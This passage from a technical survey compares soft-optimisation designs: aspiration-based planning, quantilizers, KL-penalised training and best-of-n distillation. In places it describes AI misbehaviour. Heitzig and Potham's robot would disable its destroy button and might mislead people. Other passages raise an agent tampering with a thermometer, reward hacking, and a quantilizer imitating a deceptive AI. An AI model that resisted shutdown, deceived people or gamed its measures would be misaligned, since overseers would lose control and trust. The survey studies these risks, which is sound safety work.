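Suppose a robot has to bring home an average of 5 logs per trip over many trips. It can walk to a nearby woodpile and take either 2 or 8 logs. It can drive a cart to a distant pile and load either 4 or 12, but half the time the track is flooded and the cart then comes back empty. Or it can stay at home.

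The algorithm first works out which expected totals are possible. It starts from the end of the trip and works backwards, calculating the highest expected total from each state s and after each action a:

V_max(s) = max over a of Q_max(s,a), where Q_max(s,a) = E[δ + V_max(s′)].

Here δ is the number of logs gained in one step, s′ is the state that follows, and V_max is zero once the trip is over. For example, the cart's highest expected total is half of 12, or 6. The lowest totals, V_min and Q_min, come from the same equations with a minimum in place of the maximum.

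Each action then gets its own aspiration, which is the robot's current target if the action can produce it, and otherwise the nearest total the action can produce.

| Action | Possible expected totals | Aspiration if the target is 5 | Aspiration if the target is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 2 to 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Cart | 2 to 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Next, the algorithm picks two candidate actions, one whose aspiration is at or below the target x and one whose aspiration is at or above it. Call these aspirations x₋ and x₊. It takes the second action with probability

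p = (x − x₋)/(x₊ − x₋),

and the first one otherwise. If the target is 1 and the candidates are staying and walking, p is 1/2. The robot tosses a coin, and if it walks, it takes the smaller load. If the target is 5 and the candidates are staying and the cart, p is 1 and the robot takes the cart. If both aspirations equal the target, any probability will do.

Once the robot sees what happened, the algorithm updates the target. It calculates how far up the action's range the aspiration lay,

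λ = (x(a) − Q_min(s,a))/(Q_max(s,a) − Q_min(s,a)),

and puts the new target equally far up the range of the state it has reached:

x(s′) = V_min(s′) + λ × (V_max(s′) − V_min(s′)).

For the cart, λ = (5 − 2)/(6 − 2) = 0.75. If the track is clear, the new target is 4 + 0.75 × 8 = 10 logs. If the track is under water, the robot can't get any logs, so the new target is 0. At the distant pile it loads 12 logs with probability 3/4 and 4 logs with probability 1/4, which averages 10. Half the trips fail, so the overall average is 5.

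The general proof follows the same steps. The lottery keeps the average of the action aspirations equal to the target, and the rescaling preserves that average across random outcomes because it is linear. Applying both facts backwards from the last step shows that the expected total equals the original target. The proof requires a correct world model and a target within the possible range.

An agent can meet its target on average and still behave terribly. The robot could also average 5 logs by bringing home as many as possible on 5/8 of its trips and none on the rest. The team warns that an agent told to restore the pre-industrial climate could meet its target on average by choosing at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The algorithm avoids this crude solution by keeping each action's aspiration close to the current target, but the guarantee covers only the expected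 total. There are many ways to reach that total, and whether the agent behaves safely depends on which one it chooses.

### Several measurements at once

Most tasks involve more than one quantity. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extends the method to any number d of measurements. An aspiration is then a convex region in d dimensions. One example is to buy ten apples or oranges in total, for at most one euro each. Another kind of aspiration limits the probabilities of events, so someone could ask an agent to have at least a 95% chance of delivering a parcel and at most a 1% chance of breaking something.

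The set of possible expected totals can now have very many corners. The algorithm replaces it with a simplex, which has only d + 1 corners for d measurements (a triangle for two, a tetrahedron for three). Each corner is the expected total from one complete way of behaving, called a reference policy. At each step, the agent freely picks any available action, plus one action for each corner. These extra actions can offset any shift in the expected total that the free choice would cause. The agent then calculates probabilities for these actions that make the free choice as likely as possible while keeping the expected total within the aspiration.

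Dima and colleagues prove that, given a world model of a finite environment in which no state can recur, this method meets any aspiration that overlaps the simplex. Preparing for a task takes time proportional to the number of possible transitions (combinations of a state, an action and a next state). Each decision then takes time that grows linearly with the number of actions and polynomially with the number of measurements, but does not depend on the number of states. This takes far less computation than quantilizing over whole policies, whose number grows exponentially with the number of states.

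The program must search for reference policies whose simplex contains a suitable point, and the number of tries this takes has no proven limit. In 1,000 simulations for each number of measurements d from one to eight, the average number of tries stayed below 2d + 1, which is seven for three measurements. The test environments were random trees with ten steps, two actions per step and two possible results per action. The team also illustrated the algorithm on a 5-by-5 grid, again with ten steps.

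Such a tree has about a million possible endings, so the calculation is not trivial, but with twenty steps it would have about a trillion. A running time proportional to the number of transitions is therefore good only if a computer can go through them all, which it can't in an open-ended environment. These tests also provide no evidence about safety, since the measurements were random numbers and the environments held no hidden harm for the agent to cause or avoid.

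*[Aspiration-based designs] Outlook*, a short post from April 2024, sketches a plan for larger problems. The agent would split a task into levels, with the upper level choosing subtasks and passing each one down as an aspiration. A shopping robot might decide to buy six apples from a certain merchant, then plan its movements with a separate limit on the time they take. This could greatly shorten the calculations, but someone, or some training process, has to supply the subtasks and a reliable summary of what each one leads to. If a network learned to propose the subtasks, it would make some of the choices instead of the hand-written rule, as in Gillen's design.

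### Using the remaining freedom for safety

Only a few policies maximise a given score, but many can meet an aspiration. SatisfIA's safety case depends on having these extra policies to choose from. In the example, the cart trip yields 0, 4 or 12 logs and the walk yields 2 or 8. Both average 5, but the standard deviation is about 5.6 for the cart and 3 for the walk, so an agent that prefers predictable results will usually walk.

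Dima and colleagues propose several criteria of this kind that require no knowledge of human values. One is disordering potential, which measures how unpredictable the future could become if the agent broke down or set out to cause chaos. In a world without chance, it is the logarithm of the number of different futures the agent could still bring about. An agent that keeps it low avoids positions from which it could do many different things. Another criterion is the KL divergence from a default policy, which could come from observing people do similar tasks.

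The agent chooses its action at random, and an action's probability falls exponentially as the weighted sum of its penalties rises. Always taking the action that scores best on these criteria would be maximisation again. Dima and colleagues compare this method with quantilizers, on the grounds that a random action "is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way". Members of the team have also doubted that randomness is enough, because unsafe ways of meeting a goal may not be rare.

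Unlike a quantilizer, an aspiration agent doesn't limit how much more likely a plan can become than under a trusted distribution, even if it uses human behaviour as one of its criteria. Its proof covers the quantities that designers measure, not the unmeasured harm that Taylor's bound addresses. Dima and colleagues point out that the algorithm can be adapted to behave more like a quantilizer when there is only one measurement, but by this they mean an agent that gives every feasible total above a threshold some chance. That version has no base distribution, so Taylor's bound doesn't apply to it either.

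Aspirations also leave some forms of Goodhart's law in place. They help with the extremal form by removing the pressure towards extreme values. But an agent told to keep a temperature reading between two limits could still interfere with the thermometer, and the final reading would not look extreme. Whether it did so would depend on the safety criteria and on whether the world model distinguished the reading from the temperature.

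### The attempt to learn the values

Before the project turned to explicit planning, Heitzig and Clément Dumas tried to modify standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, in which an agent learns from experience how much each action is worth. Dumas's *Aspiration-based Q-Learning* (2023) describes this work, which he did during a two-month internship under Heitzig. The algorithms build on Q-learning, which estimates Q-values, the expected total reward of taking an action in a given state and then continuing in a certain way.

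Dumas first had the agent aim for the same fraction of the way between its worst and best actions at every step, with 0 giving minimisation and 1 giving maximisation. In a bandit problem, where the agent repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain payoffs and its choices don't affect which options it has later, the total reward rose linearly with the fraction. In a small boat-racing game, the relationship looked quadratic. A designer who wanted a particular total therefore couldn't tell which fraction to set, and an agent with a fraction below 1 might still come close enough to maximising to exploit its reward.

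The next version set the target for the total reward itself and subtracted each reward as it arrived. This can fail when an early reward is larger than the target. Suppose the target is 10, the first move gives a reward of either 15 or 0 with equal probability, and the agent can collect up to 10 more afterwards. If the first reward is 15, the remaining target is −5, which the agent cannot reach, so it ends with 15. If the first reward is 0, the agent collects 10, so the average total is 12.5 instead of 10.

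Rescaling the target, as in the woodpile example, solves this in theory but was less stable in practice. Dumas attributes the instability to inaccurate Q-values. A maximising agent only has to identify the best action, but an agent that rescales its target needs accurate values. Suppose two actions are worth 4 and 10, but early in training the agent estimates them at 2 and 5. A maximiser still picks the right one. An agent with a target of 5 estimates that 5 is the most it can get, so it picks the same action and receives 10, twice its target.

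Something like this happened in the bandit experiments. The estimates were too low at first, so the agent began each episode by maximising and overshot its target. Later in training, it learned to compensate by avoiding rewards towards the end of each episode. Another variant trained the upper and lower estimates separately. After 100,000 steps in the bandit problem and the boat race, the policies behind those estimates had settled, but the estimates were still too low. With a million steps, rescaling caught up with the simpler method of subtracting rewards. This variant still did poorly on an empty grid with an exit to find, possibly because one policy had mostly learned to wait in a corner and the other to head for the exit, so they had seen different parts of the grid.

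Heitzig then changed approach. The call for volunteers for the next AI Safety Camp, *AISC project* (November 2023), still described agents that people could train to act on their own in a variety of environments. By spring 2024, the project had switched to planning with an explicit world model. Discussions with other researchers, comments from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and proposals for AI systems with provable safety properties all contributed to the decision. The team found that planning worked much better and allowed them to concentrate on how the agent decides.

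This is weak evidence that the decision rule must be written by hand. The internship was Dumas's first project in reinforcement learning, and he had no time to tune the underlying algorithm, which was unstable on the empty grid even when simply maximising. The planner also had a correct world model, so it could calculate exactly the values that the learning agents had to estimate. More importantly, the decision rule in Dumas's agents was already written by hand. The formulas for the lottery and the target were explicit, and training supplied only their inputs. The hand-written rule failed in these experiments because its learned inputs were inaccurate, which is a problem for SatisfIA's own design as soon as it has to learn its world model.

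In later comments, the team is more hopeful about learning. Dumas concluded that it would be better to train the upper and lower estimates independently, since the designers could then change the target without retraining. Dima and colleagues mention preliminary experiments with one measurement in which learning the reference policies seemed viable. If their conjecture about the number of tries is right, an agent with three measurements would need about seven rounds of learning. An earlier reinforcement-learning method for similar goals appears to need up to about 1/ε² rounds for an error of ε, or roughly 10,000 for an error of 0.01. Seven rounds would be far fewer, but each would still have to produce accurate values.

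### Maximising policies inside the agent

To find the range of possible totals, the algorithm must first work out what a maximiser and a minimiser would do. With several measurements, it builds each reference policy by choosing, in every state, the action whose expected results point most nearly in a given direction. The finished agent has to compute these policies, though it doesn't normally follow them.

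This weakens any claim that aspirations make planning easier. The aspiration agent has to find the highest possible total at least twice, which is the same problem a maximiser has to solve. It also creates a danger when a target lies beyond what an action can deliver. The algorithm then sets that action's aspiration to the nearest end of the range, and from then on the agent behaves exactly like a maximiser or a minimiser. If a user asks for the highest feasible total, the agent is a maximiser from the start.

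Designers could replace the extreme policies with more moderate ones, as both Dumas and the later planning work allow. The agent would then never follow an extreme policy merely because its target had reached the end of a range. But the guarantee would cover only targets between the moderate policies, which limits what the agent can achieve. This safeguard is similar to raising q in a quantilizer, except that no formula relates the choice of reference policies to the expected hidden harm.

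The proof also depends on the world model, as the woodpile example shows. If the track is actually clear 80% of the time instead of half, the cart trips bring home 8 logs on average, not 5, yet the decision rule still contains no error for an engineer to find. People can learn from the rule how the agent responds to its predictions, but whether the agent meets its goal depends equally on the world model, which they may not be able to read.

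A reader of Dumas's post suggested that people could at least inspect a finished policy before using it. The project team replied that this is a good idea when the policy and environment are simple enough to understand. In more complex cases, another AI might have to look for reasons why the policy is unsafe. An explicit rule makes inspection easier but doesn't remove the need for it.

### Heitzig's turn to soft maximisation

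Heitzig's more recent work keeps the explicit rule but drops the ban on maximising. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, design an agent that aims to increase people's ability to reach whatever goals they might have. The agent does not try to learn what any particular person wants. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a similar objective from a list of conditions that the objective should satisfy.

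Both papers measure a person's power in bits. If C_g is the probability that the person would reach goal g, with a discount for delay in the later version, then their power is

I = log2 Σ C_g²,

where the sum runs over all the goals the person might have. Someone who can choose with certainty among eight goals has 3 bits. Squaring makes reliable options count for more, so a choice between two certain outcomes is worth more than a choice between two coin tosses. The objective then combines the power of different people, giving most weight to those who have least. With the setting used in the 2025 paper, no gain to one other person who already has at least one bit can make up for taking away someone's last bit of choice.

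The decision rule is one line. In the 2026 version, the agent chooses action a with probability proportional to 2^(βQ(a)), where Q(a) is the long-term power, in bits, that it expects to follow from a, and β sets how hard it optimises. If β is 0, all actions are equally likely, and as β grows, the agent approaches a maximiser. Heitzig and Potham keep β finite because the world model may be wrong and the measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power.

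This is soft optimisation by a hand-written rule, but unlike a quantilizer, it has no fixed limit on how much it can raise an action's probability. At β = 5, each additional bit of expected power makes an action 32 times as likely relative to the alternatives, and two bits make it 1,024 times as likely. If the measure greatly overrates a harmful action, the agent will almost certainly take it. The papers explain the trade-off that β controls but don't derive a safe value for it. The approach also conflicts with another of SatisfIA's working hypotheses, that no agent should maximise a function of the state of the world, unless maximising softly counts as an exception.

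The 2025 paper includes a learned version. In a small grid world, a locked door separated a person from a goal that the robot did not know. The robot learned in two stages, first estimating how the person would behave for each possible goal and then learning its own values and policy. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, opened the door and moved out of the way. Heitzig and Potham expect the first stage to converge reliably in larger settings but are less sure about the second, because the robot's behaviour and the person's power depend on each other. The 2026 paper is purely theoretical. It again assumes a given world model and a finite environment without repeated states, and leaves scalable algorithms to a follow-up.

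The best argument for hand-writing in this later work is that researchers can use the formulas to predict a system's behaviour before it is built. Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot with a pause button and a destroy button, either of which it can disable. They show that under most settings it would disable the destroy button, since its destruction would permanently reduce the power of the person it helps. It would usually leave the pause button working, unless it expected people to use the buttons too often or its help mattered too much. They also expect that the robot might mislead people about one another's behaviour if false beliefs helped those people reach their goals. They consider it unclear whether such effects are undesirable, but others can read the derivation and disagree before anyone builds the robot. With a trained decision rule, researchers would probably have to discover the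 same tendencies by testing.

Trained soft optimisers now include a language model, a far more realistic system than any on which SatisfIA has demonstrated its planner. *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs* describes a 2025 project in which Benjamin Kolb and four colleagues developed practical variants of quantilization and compared them with reinforcement learning under a KL penalty. Their variants did better in both a multi-step task and a language-model setup. Two setups are limited evidence, and the team had trouble finding tasks with a suitable reference policy.

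## The view that soft optimisers should be trained

Kolb's project is an example of a third view, that training should produce the whole soft optimiser, including the part that selects. SatisfIA does not train that part. Those who hold the third view see little reason to leave it untrained, since the base distribution has to be learned anyway.

### Starting from a trained model

Demski and Garrabrant ask where a trusted distribution over plans is supposed to come from. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022), Adam Jermyn proposes using a generative model (one that produces new data resembling its training data) trained on what people do. For a language model, Jermyn suggests a prompt in which a good person is about to describe how they will do a certain task. The model would probably continue with what such a person would write, although it might instead imitate someone who only thinks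 they are good.

Sam Marks, in *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* (2022), gives a reason to expect agents built this way to behave better than optimisers. Searching for the image that a classifier rates most strongly as a cat produces a tangle of whiskers and ears, while asking a generative model for an image with the caption "cat" produces a normal picture of a cat. Marks's example of a agent with the same advantage is the decision transformer, a network that learns from records of people playing a game, including their scores. By default it imitates typical play, but if its input specifies a high score, it plays like a person who gets one. The records also contain information that the score leaves out. If the score ignores vases but nobody in the records ever knocks one over, the agent probably won't either.

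Designers can ask such a model for a high score in several ways. They can name a fixed score, which gives something like a satisficer. They can name a percentile of the scores seen so far, such as the 95th. Marks likes this method best and describes it as an implementation of a quantilizer. Or they can favour each course of action in proportion to the exponential of its score. Marks is more nervous about this last method, because it will often choose an action with a very high score even if people almost never take it.

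### Quantilizing as conditioning

The percentile method works because quantilizing is an application of Bayes' rule. Take the base distribution γ as the prior, and take "this plan scores in the top q" as the evidence. The evidence has probability q overall, and for any particular plan it is either certainly true or certainly false. So

γ(a | top q) = γ(a) × P(top q | a)/P(top q),

which is Taylor's formula for the quantilizer. A decision transformer that receives the instruction "a score in the top 5%" is therefore a quantilizer with q = 0.05, as long as its conditional predictions are accurate.

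The same reasoning applies to conditions unrelated to scores. If a condition has probability p under the base distribution, conditioning on it makes no plan more than 1/p times as likely. A prompt is one such condition. As Carey noted in *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021), a prompted language model can be regarded as a quantilizer, but its q is the probability that a person would have written that prompt, so any guarantee is very weak. Jermyn also considers a prompt that asks for an "extremely capable" good person. That prompt weakens the guarantee before anyone has scored a plan, unless the designers have separate grounds for trusting the prompted model.

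### From the condition to a training objective

A program can condition on a high score by drawing plans until one clears the threshold, which takes 1/q draws on average. To get such a plan in a single draw, engineers can train a second model, π, to imitate the conditional distribution. The standard recipe is variational inference, which looks for the distribution closest to a target among those that a given network can represent. With the quantilizer Q as the target and the KL divergence as the distance,

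KL(π‖Q) = KL(π‖γ) − E_π[log T(a)] + log q,

where T(a) is 1 for a plan in the top fraction and 0 otherwise. Since log q is a constant, minimising this distance is the same as maximising

E_π[log T(a)] − KL(π‖γ).

The first term is zero if π produces only top plans and minus infinity if it ever produces anything else. So of all the distributions that stay within the top fraction, the quantilizer is nearest to the base distribution. Its distance from the base is log2(1/q) bits, which is also its optimisation power.

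As a training signal, this is nearly useless. Most early attempts would earn minus infinity, with no indication of which came closest. In *Scalable Soft Optimization*, Kolb replaces the sharp step T with a smooth one,

σ((U(a) − θ)/w),

where σ is the logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1, θ is the score threshold and w is the width of the step. The training reward is the logarithm of this quantity. With a threshold of 10 and a width of 1, a plan that improves from 5 to 9 gains about 3.7 in reward, but one that improves from 12 to 20 gains only about 0.13. In effect, Kolb uses ordinary reinforcement learning with a cap on the total reward. The agent has to keep a running total of what it has earned, because the value of the next point depends on how close it already is to the cap.

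As the width shrinks, the optimum approaches a true quantilizer. A wider step lets through some plans below the threshold. But because the smooth step never exceeds 1, the best policy still makes no plan more than 1/E_γ[σ] times as likely as it is under the base distribution, where E_γ[σ] is the step's average height under that distribution. If few base plans clear the threshold, a wider step usually raises this average and so lowers this limit. If the threshold is far above any score the agent can reach, only the lower tail of the logistic curve matters. That tail is an exponential, so the method becomes reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

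### The KL penalty and the missing cap

Developers of language models already use that method widely. They take a model γ, a reward model that supplies U, and train π to maximise

E_π[U] − β·KL(π‖γ),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. *DreOPD* (2026) includes a short proof of what the best policy is. Define

π*(a) = γ(a)·exp(U(a)/β)/Z,

with Z chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting this into the objective gives

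E_π[U] − β·KL(π‖γ) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

The first term on the right does not depend on π, and the second is never positive, so the maximum is at π = π*.

This resembles conditioning, with exp(U/β) in place of the probability of the evidence. Unlike a probability, exp(U/β) can exceed 1, and it has no upper limit unless U has one. Suppose that scores under the base distribution follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that β is about 0.3. Outputs then outrank 99% of base plans on average, and a plan six standard deviations above the mean becomes about 1.7 million times as likely as it was under the base distribution. A quantilizer with the same average rank would make no plan more than 50 times as likely.

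The cap returns if the reward is bounded. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) replaces each score with its rank, the fraction of the base model's outputs that score lower. Ranks are spread evenly from 0 to 1 under the base distribution, so Z can be calculated exactly as β(e^(1/β) − 1). Dividing e^(1/β) by Z gives the largest factor by which any output's probability can increase, which is very close to 1/β when β is small. At β = 0.01, the cap is about 100, and outputs in roughly the top 5% become more likely while all others become less likely. A KL penalty is therefore compatible with a quantilizer's guarantee, as long as training rewards rank rather than the raw score.

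### Best-of-n as an approximate quantilizer

Best-of-n draws n outputs from a model, scores them and returns the best. Before an output can be returned it has to appear among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n·γ(a). So no output becomes more than n times as likely, and

E_BoN[c] ≤ n × E_γ[c],

which is Taylor's bound for a quantilizer with q = 1/n. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, derive the exact distribution. If the chance of drawing the same output twice is negligible, it is

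BoN(a) = γ(a) × n × F(a)^(n−1),

where F(a) is the rank of output a. With n = 100, the very best output gains the full factor of 100, an output at the 99th percentile gains a factor of 37, and an output at the median all but disappears.

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 multiplies the base probability of everything in the top 1% by 100, the most its cap allows, and excludes the rest. Best-of-100 returns something outside the top 1% about 37% of the time. Its average rank is n/(n + 1), which is 0.990 for n = 100, while the quantilizer's is 1 − q/2, or 0.995. Taylor's theorem on quantilizers implies this order, since no rule with the same cap can score higher than the quantilizer. A quantilizer could match best-of-100's average rank with a cap of 50.5 instead of 100. Best-of-n's cap is therefore about twice what its average rank requires, which weakens the guarantee by about one bit.

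| Method | Largest factor | Average rank | Average log-ratio to the base (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 100 | 0.995 | 6.6 |
| Quantilizer, q ≈ 0.02 | 50.5 | 0.990 | 5.7 |
| Best-of-100 | 100 | 0.990 | 5.2 |
| KL penalty on ranks, β = 0.01 | 100 | 0.990 | 5.2 |
| KL penalty on bell-curve scores, β ≈ 0.3 | unlimited | 0.990 | 7.8 |

Best-of-100 looks better than a quantilizer of equal rank when measured by the average log-ratio, but the largest factor is more relevant for someone worried about a few rare and catastrophic plans. A program can also recover most of the lost bit by sampling more. If it draws 1,000 plans and picks one at random from the best ten, the cap is still 100 and the average rank rises to 0.9945.

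The third and fourth methods in the table agree closely because best-of-n is the solution to a KL-penalised problem. Sessa and colleagues show that the reward in this problem is essentially log F(a) and the penalty strength is 1/(n − 1), and near the top of the ranking log F is almost the same as F − 1. This reward penalises bad outputs more than it favours excellent ones. Moving from the 1st percentile to the median adds 3.9 to the reward, while moving from the median to the top adds only 0.7. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that the reward is harder to exploit because of this and because it does not depend on the scale of the scores.

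*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, best-of-n also comes to match ordinary KL-penalised training on raw scores as outputs get longer. But n has to grow exponentially with length for this to happen, so the cap grows exponentially too.

Some recent theory arrives at Taylor's trade-off without starting from quantilizers. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) considers a cap M on how much more likely any output may become. It proves that, in the worst case, the shortfall from an ideal policy is at least a fixed fraction of the smallest possible value of

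M·ε + (the part of the ideal policy that lies beyond the cap),

where ε measures the reward model's error. A higher cap lets the system imitate more of the ideal policy but multiplies the damage from scoring errors. In practice, too, raising n eventually lowers the true reward, as *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found in experiments.

### Training a model to reproduce best-of-n

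Best-of-n needs n draws for every answer. In July 2024, two groups published distillation methods, which train a model to give the same distribution of answers in a single draw. The decision rule is still a formula that people can read, and training produces the planner.

*Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) applies the variational recipe with the best-of-n distribution as the target. They estimate ranks in advance by drawing samples from the base model and counting how many score lower. On all 5,000 prompts they checked, estimates from 250 samples per prompt were statistically indistinguishable from those from 600. Because n is only a parameter in their formula, raising it requires no extra samples. But the formula raises each rank to the power n − 1, and Sessa and colleagues warn that this makes errors in the estimated ranks matter more as n grows.

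Amini and colleagues first trained a small language model to write positive film reviews. They varied the strength of each training method and recorded how often the trained model outscored the original and how far it had moved from the original. Of the best trade-offs between these two measures, 50% came from their method, 42% from direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and 4% from standard training with a KL penalty. Actual best-of-n, which draws n answers each time, still did better than any of the trained models.

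They then distilled best-of-100 into a model that summarises Reddit posts. It beat KL-penalised training at low temperatures, which favour the model's likeliest words, and roughly equalled it at higher ones. The training posts were all about relationships, yet the model did about as well on posts from other parts of the site, so what it learned about selecting carried over to somewhat different material. It still fell short of best-of-100 itself. For one post, the original model's summary scored 3.08, the KL-penalised model's 4.59, the distilled model's 6.79 and the best-of-100 summary 9.18.

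Sessa and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, train a model to reduce its distance from the best-of-n distribution, measured in both directions. Reducing the distance in one direction amounts to imitating the best output from each of many sets of n samples, which tends to leave the model's output distribution too broad. The other direction amounts to reinforcement learning on log-rank, which tends to make the distribution too narrow. On a summarisation task with n = 8, an equal mixture of the two reduced both distances.

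They also found a way to reach a large n with few samples. Best-of-2 applied to a model that already reproduces best-of-2 gives best-of-4, so they repeatedly train the model to match the best-of-2 of a slightly older copy of itself. For each prompt, the final algorithm needs one draw from the model and two from the older copy. The model is penalised only if its output scores worse than both of the older copy's outputs. On Gemma 7B, an open-weight Google model, the algorithm gave more reward for a given KL divergence than standard training at any of four penalty strengths. Google used it to train several released models, including Gemma 1.1 and CodeGemma 1.1.

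Sessa and colleagues' method does not require anyone to choose n beforehand. They consider this an advantage, but it is a drawback for anyone who wants a quantilizer's guarantee. Each complete round doubles the cap, which reaches 1,024 after ten rounds and passes a million after twenty, and the method has no rule for when to stop. The designers would have to fix the number of rounds in advance. That is difficult in the final version because the older copy changes a little at every step, so there are no separate rounds to count.

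Marks's proposal has the same feature, because the agent's own attempts join its training data and the 95th percentile keeps rising. Marks suggests keeping half of the data human, but this only slows the drift. If the other half is the agent's latest top-5% attempts, each round can still make a favoured plan about ten times as likely, instead of twenty. Marks hopes that new behaviour will take many rounds to become common, which would give people time to notice deception or cheating and train against it. The post proposes experiments to test this but reports none.

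### Mixed results since 2024

Distillation has been less successful in control tasks, where an agent must choose physical movements. In *FASTER* (2026), a policy that learns to copy best-of-n choices did substantially worse than a method that keeps drawing candidates and filters them early. The paper attributes this to the value estimates used to choose the best candidates, which keep changing while the policy is trying to learn from them. Sessa and colleagues had an easier problem because they had trained their reward model beforehand.

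*Generative Value Classifier* (2026) tests a related shortcut, a one-step network trained to produce actions with high estimated value while staying close to a model of the demonstrated behaviour. On one simulated task, the network eventually matched best-of-n's success rate of 96%, but it learned more slowly. On another, where best-of-n reached 91%, no setting of the network worked. On a set of puzzles, the network peaked at about 30% and then declined, while best-of-n improved throughout and reached 40%. Best-of-n chooses only among actions that the behaviour model proposed, and a quantilizer's guarantee depends on this restriction. A network that follows estimated value directly can produce actions that the behaviour model would be unlikely to propose.

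Other researchers keep the n draws and train the model to make the most of them. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) motivates this by arguing that one round of distillation can only make a model as good as best-of-n from the original. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) weights each attempt by n·F^(n−1), where F is the attempt's percentile as a fraction. With n = 100, an attempt at the median has practically no influence, while one at the 99th percentile has a weight of 37. The model can therefore fail 99 times out of 100 without penalty if the remaining attempt is excellent. This may well produce better answers, but it undermines soft optimisation, because the cap of n now applies relative to the retrained model, and nothing in its training kept that model's typical output sensible.

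### Jermyn's objection

Jermyn accepts that a trained generative model is the natural base for a quantilizer, but doubts that quantilizing improves it much. Selecting the best of 1/q draws provides log2(1/q) bits of optimisation power, while the bound on harm loosens by a factor of 1/q. A thousand draws provide about ten bits and make the guarantee a thousand times weaker. Jermyn expects developers could improve performance more cheaply by training bigger models for longer.

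He also argues that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its base model to the extent that it is more powerful. A system that draws once acts like a random good person, who is very unlikely to take over the world or solve quantum chemistry. As the number of draws grows, the highest-scoring output is increasingly likely to imitate someone exceptional, such as a great biologist having the best insight of their life. With still more draws, it might imitate a deceptive AI pretending to be that biologist.

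The conditional view lets us quantify this fear. Suppose that one output in a million imitates a deceptive AI and that all such outputs score above the selection threshold. If 1% of the human-like outputs also clear the threshold, a selected output has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming from the deceptive imitation. If only one human-like output in 100,000 clears it, the chance is about 9%. The argument is therefore strongest for tasks that people can hardly do, where a high score is evidence that something inhuman produced the plan, and weaker for tasks that competent people do safely every day. The factor of 1/q is also a worst case, and even in that case, moderate selection improved average true utility in the earlier worked example.

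One commenter replied that Jermyn had made the wrong comparison. The commenter argued that quantilizers should be safer than systems that don't start from a generative model when the training distribution is safe and the task needs little filtering, and was more worried about unsafe training distributions than about the statistical trade-off. To address the compute that sampling requires, the commenter suggested training a student model on the filtered outputs, which is close to what the distillation papers did two years later. Distillation moves the computation for sampling from use to training. It doesn't change the number of bits or weaken the link between bits and risk, so it answers only the half of Jermyn's objection that concerns compute.

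Another commenter pointed out that the guarantee disappears if a plan's hidden cost has no upper limit, and Jermyn agreed that useful limits are doubtful. Taylor's theorem requires a limit only on the average hidden cost under the base distribution. But if a few very rare plans are enormously harmful, that average is hard to estimate from any sample of ordinary behaviour, so the doubt remains in practice.

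In the same discussion, the proponent of online generative modelling suggested that instead of asking for the world's best biologist, developers could keep asking for a pretty good one while the model's standard for "pretty good" gradually rose. Jermyn agreed that this seemed better than asking directly for a superhuman model, but thought it plausible that a continuous path leads from the median human to a very dangerous misaligned model.

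### Whether anyone knows how to train a quantilizer

In June 2026, Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill published *Risk-Averse AIs* with Forethought, a research organisation. The report proposes training AI systems to value extra resources less the more they already have. A misaligned system trained this way would prefer a small, reliable payment for cooperating to a gamble on rebellion. When a reader asked whether the two authors knew Taylor's paper, one of them replied in the Forethought discussion that quantilizers were a cool idea and similar in spirit, but added, "I think 'How would you actually train a quantilizer?' is an open problem."

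The distillation methods answer part of this question. For single-response tasks with a fixed scorer and moderate n, engineers have an objective whose optimum is the best-of-n distribution, and training gets reasonably close to it. Training a true quantilizer would take only a small change, such as using random draws from the top 1% instead of best-of-100 winners. Kolb's capped reward is another route.

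Confirming that a trained model respects its cap is harder. Amini et al. and Sessa et al. report average rewards, win rates and KL divergences. A model could do well on all of these while making some very rare output thousands of times as likely as before, and a test of ordinary size would probably never produce that output. Thornley and MacAskill also want a disposition that would still hold in a system with goals of its own. Training a model to reproduce the outputs of a soft decision rule does not show that it would choose softly when pursuing its own goals.

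## Whether the base distribution and the cut-off can be specified by hand

A hand-built quantilizer needs a base distribution and a cut-off. In 2022 the alignment researchers Alex Turner and Garrett Baker argued against agents that search for the plan a grader rates highest, because a capable enough agent will find plans that fool the grader. They considered quantilizing as a possible fix for an AI meant to make diamonds, and asked which base distribution and cut-off would leave mostly plans that produce actual diamonds. They doubted that any cut-off would do so if the base distribution made every plan equally likely.

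Gillen answered that the base distribution should be a model of human behaviour, or at least a distribution over plans whose outcomes people can evaluate, and that the threshold should follow from uncertainty about utility, as in his derivation. He thought a suitable threshold could exist even for the uniform distribution, but only if the goal were known extremely well. Useful plans are very rare among random ones, and it is hard to establish how reliable a proxy is on random plans.

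### Uniform, recorded and learned base distributions

The uniform distribution is the easiest to write down, but sampling from it can almost never give a good result. For example, a program that fills 50 empty Sudoku cells with random digits solves the puzzle about once in 5 × 10^47 attempts. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* uses Sudoku to make a related point about imitation. An AI may be able to solve the puzzle but not the way a person does, in which case its model of a person will usually fill in the grid incorrectly. A quantilizer based on that model will usually fail too, unless q is very small. The table shows how small q must be for the quantilizer to solve the puzzle every time, assuming that mistakes in different cells are independent.

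| Base distribution | Cut-off needed | Optimisation power | Possible increase in hidden harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random digits | 2 × 10^−48 | 158 bits | 5 × 10^47 times |
| Imitator, 50% right per cell | 10^−15 | 50 bits | 10^15 times |
| Imitator, 90% right per cell | 0.005 | 7.6 bits | 194 times |
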